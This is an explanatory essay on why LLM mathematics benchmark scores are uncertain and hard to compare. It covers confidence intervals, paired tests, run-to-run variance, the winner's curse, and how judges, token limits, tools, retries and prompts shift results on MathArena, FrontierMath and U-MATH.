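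The first kind of luck, the choice of problems, matters for a calculus benchmark because the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model does calculus. Someone who cares only about the problems in the set can ignore this luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published.

### Small sets and scores near 100%

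The simple formula breaks down when a model gets nearly everything right. If the model solves all 41 problems, then p = 1 and the standard error is zero, as if we could be certain that it would never fail a problem of this kind.

Dekoninck and colleagues had a milder form of this problem on MathArena. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55 of the 57 ArXivMath questions in the August 2026 edition, and the formula gave an interval from 91.7% to 101.3%.

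The formula assumes that chance variation in scores follows a symmetrical bell curve, which is a good approximation only for large sets and for scores well away from 0% and 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured the effect by simulating benchmarks for models whose true accuracy was known. With 100 problems, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer problems. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the model's own results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

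They recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval is centred closer to 50% than the measured score and can't go past 0% or 100%. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every true accuracy is equally likely, which is then updated on the results. For a model that solves all 41 problems, the Wilson interval runs from 91.4% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 91.6% to 99.9%. For GPT-6.1 Sol's 55 out of 57, the Wilson interval is 88.1% to 99.0%.

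Miller accepts the simple formula when there are many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for thousands. The Wilson interval is just as good on large sets and takes one line of code, so there is little reason not to use it everywhere.

### Comparing models problem by problem

If we know only the total scores of two models, we have to estimate the standard error of the gap by taking the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. When the two standard errors are similar, the result is about 1.4 times either one. Two models near 76% on Tier 4 would have to be about 18 points apart, or nearly eight problems, before we could rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

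We can do better if both models attempted the same problems and we know which ones each solved. A paired comparison uses only the problems that one model solved and the other failed, because problems with the same result for both don't show which model is better.

Suppose two models attempt the 285 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3. Model A alone solves 20 of them and model B alone solves 10, so A leads by 3.5 points. If the models were equally good, each of these 30 problems would be as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a coin. The probability that 30 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10, in either direction, is about 0.10. A gap this large would therefore turn up about one time in ten between equally good models, which is suggestive but weak evidence. (The 0.10 is not the probability that the models are equally good.)

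The same 3.5-point lead can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how often the models disagree:

| Only A solves | Only B solves | A's lead | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 3.5 points | 0.013 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.5 points | 0.10 |
| 60 | 50 | 3.5 points | 0.39 |

Developers rarely publish results for each problem, but total scores can still show that a lead is too small to pass this test. The best case for the leader is that it solved every problem its rival solved. A lead of five problems would then be a 5 to 0 split, and the probability of a split that uneven in either direction by chance is 2/32, or about 0.06. So if each model is run once, a lead of five problems or fewer can't pass the test at the 5% level, however many problems the benchmark has.

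Claude Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 is five problems ahead of the 76% listed for Google's AI co-mathematician, one fewer than the six needed for significance. On MathArena's Lean problems, Opus 5.5 solved 25 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 19. That lead of six is significant only if Sol solved no problem that Opus failed. If Opus alone solved seven problems and Sol alone solved one, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance would rise to 0.07.

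U-MATH's subject scores show that o1 solved ten more problems than o3-mini in multivariable calculus, while o3-mini solved three more in algebra, three more in differential calculus and one more in series. So o1 solved at least ten problems that o3-mini missed, and o3-mini solved at least seven that o1 missed. Even if the models' results differed on only those 17 problems, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 would have a probability of 0.63 if the models were equally good. The published results therefore give no reason to think that either model is better overall.

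Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found a rule of thumb for cases where only total scores are available. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. For two models near 93% on U-MATH's text problems, the gap would have to be about 1.7 points, or 15 problems, to count as more than chance.

### Running a model more than once

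*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Scores varied by as much as 15 points on AIME 2024, a school competition with 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

This variation affected published claims. Several groups trained DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B further by reinforcement learning and announced better results. One of these models, Open-RS1, came from a project that reported gains of 10 to 15% on competition problems. Averaged over ten runs, it scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found solid gains across benchmarks for only one of the retrained models, DeepScaleR. Even DeepScaleR scored only 31.0% on OCWCourses, the MIT set from 2022, compared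 with 30.5% for the original.

They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. This is good advice, but it reduces only the variation between runs, not the variation due to the choice of problems. R1-Distill 1.5B's score on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for one run, so about 6.7 points must come from the choice of problems. (The squares add: 4.8² + 6.7² ≈ 8.3².) Averaging ten runs cuts the between-run part to 1.5 points but leaves the other part unchanged, so the total falls only to about 6.9.

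Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models. The choice of problems then matters less, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both. In Wang's measurements, most of the remaining variation usually came from differences between runs. His example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them and we compare only the total scores from single runs, the gap must be 11 points to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

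A developer could also make a model's answers less random by setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable token. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's chances of solving true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always solves the questions where its chance was above one half and never solves the others. This removes the variation between runs but makes the variation between questions much larger. The standard error of a single run stays the same, and repeating the run no longer reduces it. The change can also shift the average score. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%.

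Chernyshev and colleagues used a single attempt for U-MATH because they had tried four with some of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, and saw no significant variation between runs. A single attempt is reasonable for 900 problems and gaps of several points. But a standard deviation of half a point between runs would look negligible in such a check and still be larger than the gap between o1 and o3-mini.

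Miller also calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But this example assumes no run-to-run variation. With the variation he assumes elsewhere in the paper and one attempt per question, the same formula gives about 3,900. A benchmark needs fewer questions when scores are high, because high scores vary less by chance. For two models near 93%, Wang's rule of thumb implies about 560.

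### Versions of the same problem

The formula also assumes that the problems are independent, but randomised versions of the same problem are not. A model that can't do a certain kind of integral will probably fail all three versions of a problem that requires it.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems in which each template has many versions with different details. The study had one small model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, answer the problems and then repeatedly drew sets of 100. The standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten versions of each of ten templates. The simple formula gave nearly the same margin in both cases, so its 95% intervals contained the true value only 51% of the time in the second case.

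The textbook correction divides the number of problems by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of versions of each problem. The correlation ρ is 0 if the versions are unrelated and 1 if a model always solves all of them or none. Qiu found a ρ of about 0.74. Ten versions of each of ten templates then have a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones.

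UGMathBench has 5,062 problems with three versions each, or 15,186 versions in total. o1-mini's average and effective accuracy, together with the estimated share of problems it failed in every version, imply a correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.7 between its results on versions of the same problem. The 15,186 versions therefore give about as much information as 6,300 independent problems. With one version of each problem, o1-mini's average score would have a margin of 1.3 points, and using all three versions reduces it only to about 1.15. Treating all the versions as independent would give a margin of 0.74 points, which is too narrow.

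The simplest remedy is to average each model's results over the versions of a problem and count the problem once. Miller's clustered standard errors make much the same correction for groups of any size. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered errors were three times as large as the simple ones. Neither method is reliable with a handful of groups. Qiu's intervals, which came from resampling whole templates, contained the true value only 85% of the time when there were ten templates.

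Repeated attempts at one problem also shouldn't be treated as independent. Dekoninck and colleagues give GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 91.5% on the September ArXivMath questions a margin of 5.3 points, which assumes 106 independent attempts, but Sol made two attempts at each of 53 questions. If both attempts at a question always had the same result, the margin would be 7.5 points, so the right margin is between 5.3 and 7.5 points.

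### Scores for small categories

Tables of results by subject often contain categories too small to interpret. U-MATH has only four problems on sequences and series that come with an image, so each counts for 25 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 0% on them and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 50%. The o1 model, which could see the images, scored 75%, but so did four models that could not. A score of 75% on four problems has a Wilson interval from 30% to 95%, and a score of 50% on the ten precalculus problems with images has one from 24% to 76%. Chernyshev and colleagues sensibly put an asterisk on categories with fewer than 30 problems.

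Larger categories have a different problem because readers notice the biggest gap, such as o1's ten-problem lead over o3-mini in multivariable calculus (138 of 150 solved, against 128). On its own, this lead would be significant at the 5% level if o3-mini solved no more than five problems that o1 failed. But there are six subjects, and if six independent comparisons are each tested at that level, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 26%. A common correction divides the 5% by six, and the lead then passes only if o3-mini solved at most one such problem.

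### Why the top score is usually too high

The same kind of selection affects the top of a leaderboard, through what statisticians call the winner's curse. The model in first place is probably good but probably also lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true accuracy.

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 76% and take Tier 4 once. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 86% on average, by chance alone. The effect is smaller for real models because they tend to miss the same problems, which makes their errors correlated.

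*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to estimate how much chance inflates the top score on a benchmark. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, ranks all the models on that sample, and measures how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The estimate is the average excess, scaled down because the sample is smaller than the benchmark.

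The correction was tested by ranking the models on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. It reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. Across 14 benchmarks, none of them in university mathematics, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

The most detailed example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, which falls to 78.3% after correcting for an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Each kept first place in only about 30% of the resamples, and the top 13 models were too close to separate. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were less than 0.9 points.

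The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. If Tier 4 had a similar number of models near the top, the inflation on its 41 problems would be about 3 points. Keeping the problems secret doesn't reduce the inflation, because it comes from luck rather than from earlier exposure to the problems.

Testing models on new problems helps distinguish a real lead from chance, because a model that came first by luck is unlikely to be as lucky again. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest ArXivMath score of the five models in MathArena's main results table in August, September and October 2026, each time on different questions. Those three first places are better evidence of a real lead than its margin in any one month.

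### Estimating scores on tests a model did not take

Dekoninck and colleagues can't afford to run every model on every benchmark, so MathArena's overall ranking relies partly on estimates. These come from item response theory, a method that examination boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of model m on question q is

p = σ(α(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

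Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is 50% when ability equals difficulty. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, the expected score is 73% if α = 1 and 95% if α = 3.

MathArena fits θ, d and α to all the results it has collected, including those from retired benchmarks. Each model keeps its actual score on every question it attempted, and the formula estimates its scores on the rest. Its overall score is the average of these scores over the questions in current use.

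The method assumes that one number can describe a model's mathematical ability, so a model that does well on one kind of question should do well on the others. MathArena's own results show that this doesn't always hold. Gemini 4 Argon is much better at finding answers than at reporting that it can't prove a false statement, and Opus 5.5 does unusually well in Lean. If either model hadn't been tested on the benchmark where it differs most from its usual level, the formula would probably have predicted the wrong score.

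Dekoninck and colleagues measured this error by hiding one benchmark result at a time and predicting it from the rest, and found an average error of 5.5 points over 258 predictions. The effect on an overall score depends on how much is missing. DeepSeek V4.1 has no result for the 53 Lean problems, which are 14% of the 373 questions in current use, so an error of 5.5 points there would change its overall score of 40.5% by less than a point. For a model with few recent results, most of that error would carry over to its overall score.

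The ranking also depends on which benchmarks go into it. When Dekoninck and colleagues removed one family of benchmarks at a time, seven of the top ten models always stayed in the top ten, but one of those seven moved six places.

To find the margins for the overall scores, they simulated the results 1,000 times from the fitted formula. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 80.6% had an interval from 78.2% to 83.0% and a rank of first or second. The true margins are probably wider, because the simulations assume that the formula is correct and leave out the variation that would come from using a different set of questions. Even without that variation, GPT-6 Sol (75.6%) could rank anywhere from second to sixth and Opus 5.5 (75.3%) anywhere from third to seventh, so their order in the table is very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

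## Why does the same model get different scores in different papers?

GPT-4o scored 46.4% on the text problems in the first version of the U-MATH paper and 53.9% in a later version. A gap of 7.5 points on 900 problems would rarely arise by chance. Between the two versions, Chernyshev and colleagues changed the model that judged the answers from GPT-4o to o3-mini. Other models' scores also rose, by different amounts.

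| Model | First version (GPT-4o as judge) | Later version (o3-mini as judge) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 59.0% | 68.7% | +9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4% | 53.9% | +7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.1% | 40.7% | +4.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 26.1% | 33.7% | +7.6 |

GPT-4o's scores in algebra and precalculus changed by only about one percentage point, while its average over the other four subjects rose from 27.0% to 38.3%. A change of judge could explain this, because GPT-4o, when used as a judge, often fails to recognise equivalent calculus answers. The revision may have changed other things, and the totals don't show how much each change contributed.

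Most of the test settings besides the judge can also change a score, some by a point or two and some by a factor of two or three.

### The model, its effort and the prompt

Scores can differ because two different models share a name. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could answer 25% of FrontierMath's questions, but o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025). The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, described the public o3 as "a different model" tuned for chat and products, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

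Many reasoning models also have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they do before they answer. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models offer low, medium and high. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the first services to host these models ignored the setting and always used medium. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes a similar fault at Amazon Bedrock, another hosting service. When Epoch AI accessed Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, all three settings gave the same performance. An evaluator can therefore unknowingly report a score as "high" effort when the model ran at a different setting.

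The effect of reasoning effort on university mathematics scores is less clear. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.7% on MathArena's September 2026 ArXivMath questions at high effort and with tools. In a side experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues gave it three new sets of questions from September papers, without tools and at medium effort, because it kept failing at high effort. It scored between 51.5% and 76.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol also had no tools in this experiment and stayed at about 90%, so the lower effort probably explains some of Gemini's drop. But nobody reviewed the new questions by hand, and one of the three sets was clearly harder than the others.

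The prompt usually matters less for current models. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that each used a different prompt and that the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with GPT-OSS, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is no more than it varied with the settings unchanged.

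For some models, though, a single phrase in the prompt can change the score. When Dekoninck and colleagues first tested Gemini 3 Flash, it did much worse than Google had reported and sometimes failed easy problems while solving hard ones. The cause was the instruction "think step by step", which made the model stop reasoning too early. Older benchmarks, including U-MATH, routinely give such an instruction because it helped earlier models.

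On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, xAI's Grok 4 often gave only a final answer where the task was to write a proof. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that its score rose from 12% to 21% with a short prompt that xAI suggested and had used in training. The second score wasn't directly comparable with those of the other models, which had kept the original prompt, but the first didn't measure Grok's ability to write proofs very well. MathArena published both results and explained the difference, which seems the best way to handle such a case.

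### The number of attempts

Papers may run a model several times on each problem and combine the results differently, which can change its score. For example, one ArXivMath question concerns networks of one-way links in which each point has at most four links. It asks what fraction of the points, if chosen well, is always enough to remove so that no closed loops remain. The answer is 3/7, but only 10.4% of all the models' attempts gave it, and the other 89.6% gave 2/5. If one model's attempts split this way, a majority vote would mark the problem wrong, while a rule that accepts any correct attempt would mark it right.

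Suppose one model answered in those proportions and made eight independent attempts:

- Its average score on the question would be 10.4%.
- If one right answer in eight were enough, it would get the point about 58% of the time, because 1 − 0.896⁸ ≈ 0.58.
- If the most common answer counted, it would almost never get the point.

All three numbers describe the same model. The average is the easiest to compare between papers, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The score for at least one success can only rise as attempts are added, so it means little unless the paper reports how many attempts the model made.

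Some evaluations generate several answers and select one for grading. For the 2025 olympiad, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to a problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked only the winner. This method had almost doubled the models' performance in earlier work on proofs. A results table might still list such a score as a single attempt, since the model submitted one solution.

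### How a token limit turns into a wrong answer

The limits on the length of a response differ enormously between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UGMathBench | 2,048 output tokens | Temperature 0 |
| U-MATH | 4,096 output tokens, or 32,768 for reasoning models | One attempt |
| QEDBench | Up to 16,384 output tokens | Up to 2,000 seconds; a score of 0 if repeated tries fail |
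| FrontierMath | 1,000,000 tokens, counting input and output | Python; the model must answer once it reaches 660,000 |

A model that reaches its token limit stops partway through its working. In U-MATH's particle problem, for instance, it might have found the velocity and acceleration correctly and still be checking the signs. Because it hasn't given a final answer, it scores zero, the same as a model that can't differentiate. FrontierMath reduces this risk by making the model submit an answer while it still has about a third of its tokens left.

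A length limit can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A would solve 90% of a set with unlimited space, but 15% of its correct solutions exceed the limit. It will score 76.5%. Model B solves only 80%, but all its solutions fit within the limit, so it ranks higher. Harder problems usually take more working, so A will lose these points mostly on the hardest topics, where the losses are easy to mistake for gaps in its knowledge.

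Xu and colleagues set the same limit of 2,048 tokens for consistency between models. That may have been enough for most 2024 models, which wrote short solutions, but many current models need far more. GPT-5.4 averaged about 34,000 output tokens per attempt on BrokenArXiv, and the open model Step 3.5 Flash averaged about 86,000. BrokenArXiv consists of research questions, and a calculus exercise should take fewer tokens. But Epoch AI found that the larger GPT-OSS model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run even on GPQA Diamond, where the final answer is one letter.

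A new model's score on UGMathBench under the original limit may mostly reflect how briefly the model writes. If the limit is raised, the score is no longer comparable with those published in 2024, so the only real solution is to rerun the older models with the higher limit too.

Models have also run into token limits on FrontierMath. In its 2025 report on Grok 4, Epoch AI said that more and more models were reaching the limit, then 100,000 tokens, and that it planned to rerun several of them with a higher one. The limit is now ten times as high, so some of the progress since then may come from models having enough tokens to finish.

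A paper can show how much the token limit matters by reporting how many responses reached it. If 1% did, a higher limit would have raised the score by about one point at most, but if 20% did, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A higher limit would not have made all of those responses correct, however. Epoch AI saw a few cases in which a model repeated part of its response until it ran out of tokens.

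Time limits have the same effect. The service that hosts the GLM models sent requests through a server that cut off any connection that had been idle for several minutes. GLM therefore failed to respond on the problems that needed the most thought, and the scores Dekoninck and colleagues got were much too low. The developer told them to stream the response, receiving it piece by piece as the model wrote it, which kept the connection active.

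### Tools and harnesses

Letting a model run code can change what a problem tests. The last question on one of the 2025 AIME exams asks for the number of ordered triples of positive integers, each at most 3⁶ = 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. There are about 387 million triples, so a short program can check them all and count the ones that work. Solving the problem by hand takes some number theory and lengthy casework. Grok 4 solved it in two of 100 attempts without tools. Epoch AI argues that scores obtained with Python shouldn't count for this competition, because the organisers wrote it for people working by hand.

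Access to tools also affects scores on university benchmarks. U-MATH leaves out calculator problems, but a model with computer algebra software can do many of U-MATH's integrals with one command. An engineer may want exactly that from a model, but it is a different skill from finding the right substitution. A paper that allows tools therefore shouldn't compare its scores with U-MATH's published ones.

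The number of tool calls a model is allowed can matter as much as whether it has tools at all. When Dekoninck and colleagues started testing models on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, they allowed 20 tool calls per problem, which was plenty for the models of September 2025. A few months later, a user suggested that the limit was holding back some open models. When the team raised it to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Closed models had been better at staying within the limit and gained less.

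Identical settings make two scores comparable, but they don't make either score a good measure of ability. Every model had the same limit of 20 calls, but the test measured how well a model could solve the puzzles within that limit, which people using a model for such work wouldn't care about.

The harness has a large effect on programming scores. According to Epoch AI, changing it moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI recommends using one standard harness to compare models, and each company's own product to find out what the best models can do.

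The harness seems to matter much less in mathematics. Since August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues have run every model in the harness its developer recommends, and they checked how much this choice affects the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 40.4% and 42.7% on ArXivMath in three harnesses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.1% in one harness and 45.3% in each of three others.

This is reassuring for final-answer questions, where a harness mainly has to let the model run code. The check covered only two models and about 50 questions for each, so it could have missed a difference of several points. It also didn't cover Lean, where the harness may matter more because writing Lean is closer to programming.

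### Which problems, and which judge

Papers can use the same benchmark name for different sets of problems. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical difficulties. Leaving out 23 tasks can change a score by up to 4.6 points, which is more than many of the gaps between leading models.

Corrections to a benchmark can have a larger effect, as they did in version 2 of FrontierMath. To adjust for them in its index of model capabilities, Epoch AI rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. With 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 faulty, an old score of 20% becomes about 35%. This is a sensible estimate for an index that combines many benchmarks, but it assumes that the faults lowered every model's score by the same proportion.

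Even among good judges, the choice of judge can affect one model's score much more than the others'. Dekoninck and colleagues regraded the September BrokenArXiv responses with three stronger judges. The scores of ten of the eleven models changed by at most 2.3 points. The other model, Muse Spark Open, gained between 5.0 and 7.5 points, enough to rise from tenth place to eighth with one of the new judges. Some of its answers were ambiguous or incomplete, so judges could reasonably grade them differently.

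### Failed calls and faulty runs

Most evaluators of large models send each problem over the internet to a provider that runs the model, and sometimes no usable answer comes back. If 10% of the requests fail and the evaluator marks those problems wrong, a model that would have scored 90% gets 81%.

Evaluators treat these failures differently. Gonzalez and colleagues retried a failed call up to three times and then gave the proof a zero, reasoning that a user would have received nothing either. That is reasonable for judging a service, but the score then reflects the reliability of the connection as well as the quality of the mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues repeat a failed call until it succeeds. If a model fails too often, they wait for a more stable service, because they have found that many retries can raise or lower a score. This may be because long responses fail more often than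 short ones, so repeating a call until it succeeds favours short responses.

Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and found that every model's score varied between providers. Some providers refused requests when they were busy. Others returned empty or incomplete responses, or applied a lower token limit than they advertised. These problems affected newer models more, and those are the models that people most want to test quickly. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted errors that remained after three retries as wrong answers to show how much the providers differed. It normally removes such errors before it publishes a score.

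Some of the faulty runs that MathArena lists had ordinary causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its answer in a box, however detailed the instructions, so Dekoninck and colleagues began asking models to restate unboxed answers. In another case, their software reported to models that every C++ program had finished almost instantly, even when it had run for the full two minutes allowed. Gemini 3 Pro interpreted this as a sign that its programs were being stopped early and began running its C++ code through the Python tool instead. The fault affected few responses because models rarely used C++.

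Some of these faults affected the public leaderboard for a time, but the team found most of them before publishing. Its main safeguard is to reproduce the developer's scores first whenever it can. If the scores differ, it doesn't publish until it has explained or fixed the difference. This is how it discovered that hosting services were ignoring GPT-OSS's effort setting, and it then ran the model on its own machines.

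The safeguard failed with Claude Opus 4.6. The model matched its almost perfect published score on the 2026 AIME but then did badly on Apex Shortlist, a harder set of competition problems, where it kept reaching its 128,000-token limit. People who run other benchmarks suggested an old setting that Anthropic's software warned against, and with it the model rarely ran out of tokens. A successful check on easy problems, which need little working, therefore doesn't prove that the settings are right for hard ones.

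Checking results against developers' scores may also introduce a small bias. Developers are unlikely to publish a score that a fault has made too low, so the comparison mostly exposes faults that lower the evaluator's score. If a mistake raised both scores, such as an error in a shared answer key, the scores would agree and the comparison would not reveal it.

### o3-mini on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement over a mathematics score involved several of these settings. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort, when told to use Python, solved more than 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch AI tested the same model at high effort and got 11%.

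To explain the difference, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time, or tested it on a different set of problems.

It is now well established that the model had far more time to reason in the high-scoring run than OpenAI allowed it when serving ordinary users. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, read the model's working from that run and described it as extremely long. The model challenged its own reasoning, often identified its own mistakes, and backtracked until it reached a solution it expressed confidence in.

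The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI may have tested o3 on an early edition with 180 problems, whereas its own test used 290. If OpenAI also used the early edition for o3-mini, the model's 32% score means it solved about 58 problems. If all 180 problems were among the 290 and o3-mini solved none of the other 110, it would still have scored 20% on the full set, nearly twice what Epoch AI measured.

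The role of the harness is unclear because OpenAI didn't publish the details. Glazer also mentioned majority voting as a possibility. OpenAI described the score as a first attempt, which seems to count against majority voting, but that description doesn't cover what happened within the attempt.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had an unfair advantage because it owned the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50 of the 300 problems it had commissioned. This could be a reason to distrust both scores, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between them, because training on the answers should have raised o3-mini's score in Epoch AI's test as well.

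OpenAI's announcement included a second, much lower score for o3-mini, of 10% or less, which agrees well with Epoch AI's 11%. The same was true of o3, whose high score came from what OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, called "aggressive test-time compute settings". So the two organisations largely agreed about what the models could do under ordinary conditions. Confusion arose because people quoted the higher number as though it were the model's score, when users could not get that performance from the models available to them.

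### Copying a score from another paper

Running every other model again is expensive, so authors often copy those models' scores from earlier papers and run only their own. Suppose a team builds a model exactly as good as GPT-4o, marks its U-MATH answers with o3-mini, and copies GPT-4o's 46.4% from the first version of the U-MATH paper. The team's model will score about 54%, and the team will report a false improvement of 7.5 points.

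This kind of error tends to favour the new model. The team will have noticed and fixed any problems with its own model, such as running out of tokens or putting answers in the wrong format, but nobody does that for a copied score. The error can favour the rival instead if the copied score came from unusually generous settings, as o3-mini's 32% did. Databases of scores carry the same risk. Epoch AI's index, for example, uses the highest score it has for each model across effort levels and providers, because it is meant to show the most that each model can do.

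However, copied scores are often about right. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own results and found no significant difference for any of them. Seven of the published scores came from the models' developers, and six of those were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. If developers' scores were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch AI's, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of exaggeration. In mathematics, xAI's scores for Grok 4 on AIME and another school competition, HMMT, also agreed with MathArena's.

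GPQA Diamond and AIME scores are the easiest to reproduce because each answer is a letter or a whole number and the model needs no tools. Even so, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI thinks the settings differed, but it couldn't identify the cause because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

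Scores for written proofs are the least safe to copy from one paper into another. xAI's own graders gave Grok 4 Heavy 62% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. That score included partial credit on the two hardest problems, and Epoch AI's reviewer would have been inclined to mark one of those solutions more harshly. Graders at another company might have been stricter or more generous, and changing the model's settings would not reveal that difference.

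Copying a published score is acceptable if the original evaluator published the settings and the new model is run with the same settings and judge. It is also reasonable when the gap between models is much larger than any difference in settings could plausibly cause, provided the table marks the score as copied. On U-MATH, a change of judge could erase a 4-point lead but not a 40-point one. If the old responses are public, as MathArena's are, a team can regrade them with its own judge, which costs much less than rerunning the models.

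The table below lists what two papers should have in common before a reader compares their scores, and when a difference does little harm.

| Setting | What the papers should share | When a difference does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact release and reasoning effort | The provider differs, but the evaluator has reproduced a known score on problems of similar difficulty |
| Problems | Benchmark version and subset | Both papers give results for each problem, so readers can compare the ones in common |
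| Prompt | Instructions and answer format | Other prompts give each model about the same score |
| Length and time | Token limit, what counts towards it, and time limit | Hardly any responses reach either paper's limits |
| Tools | Access to code and the internet, and the number of calls | The harnesses differ but offer the same tools, and the models rarely use all their calls |
| Attempts | The rule for combining them | Both papers report an average over attempts, even if the number differs |
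| Marking | Judge, its instructions, and the rule for partly right answers | One judge marks both sets of responses again |
| Failed calls | Number of retries and the mark for a failure | No failures remain in either run |

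## What does a claim of a state-of-the-art result establish?

In autumn 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the best model on MathArena, with an overall score of 80.6%. Such a claim has weaker and stronger interpretations, and the stronger ones need evidence that a leaderboard doesn't contain.

| What the claim might mean | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Sol got this score on these questions under these settings | Marked responses, published settings and a sound answer key |
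| Sol did better than the other models tested | The same questions and comparable settings for every model, and a gap too large for chance |
| Sol is the best model available | Tests of every serious rival, including those released since |
| Sol is better at university mathematics | Similar results on other sets that cover the subjects of a degree |
| Sol can do a student's or a mathematician's work | Tests of the work itself, judged by people who know it |

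### What makes up the 80.6%

MathArena's overall scores can include estimates for questions that a model did not attempt, but Sol's apparently doesn't. Sol has results for all seven current editions, and their average, weighted by number of questions, is about 80.5%.

But the score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of problems that Sol solved. Of the 373 current questions, 163 come from BrokenArXiv, where a model gets two thirds of the credit for admitting that it can't prove a false statement. A model that always did this and failed everything else would score 29% overall. Sol averaged about 93% on final answers, 83% on false statements and 36% on Lean proofs.

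The claim is well supported as a report of what Sol did. The team publishes the questions, responses and settings, so readers can check individual marks.

### Whether Sol beat the other models

The runners-up were GPT-6 Sol with 75.6% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with 75.3%. Every model ran in its developer's recommended harness, and chance alone would rarely produce a lead as large as Sol's.

The lead depends more on how the average is weighted. Opus solved 47.2% of the Lean problems and Sol 35.8%, but Lean counts for only 14% of the average. Its weight is low because turning theorems into Lean is expensive and the team makes a new Lean edition only once a quarter, not because Lean is less important. If the three benchmarks counted equally, Sol's lead over Opus would shrink from 5.3 points to about 1.5. If Lean counted for more than about 40%, Opus would lead.

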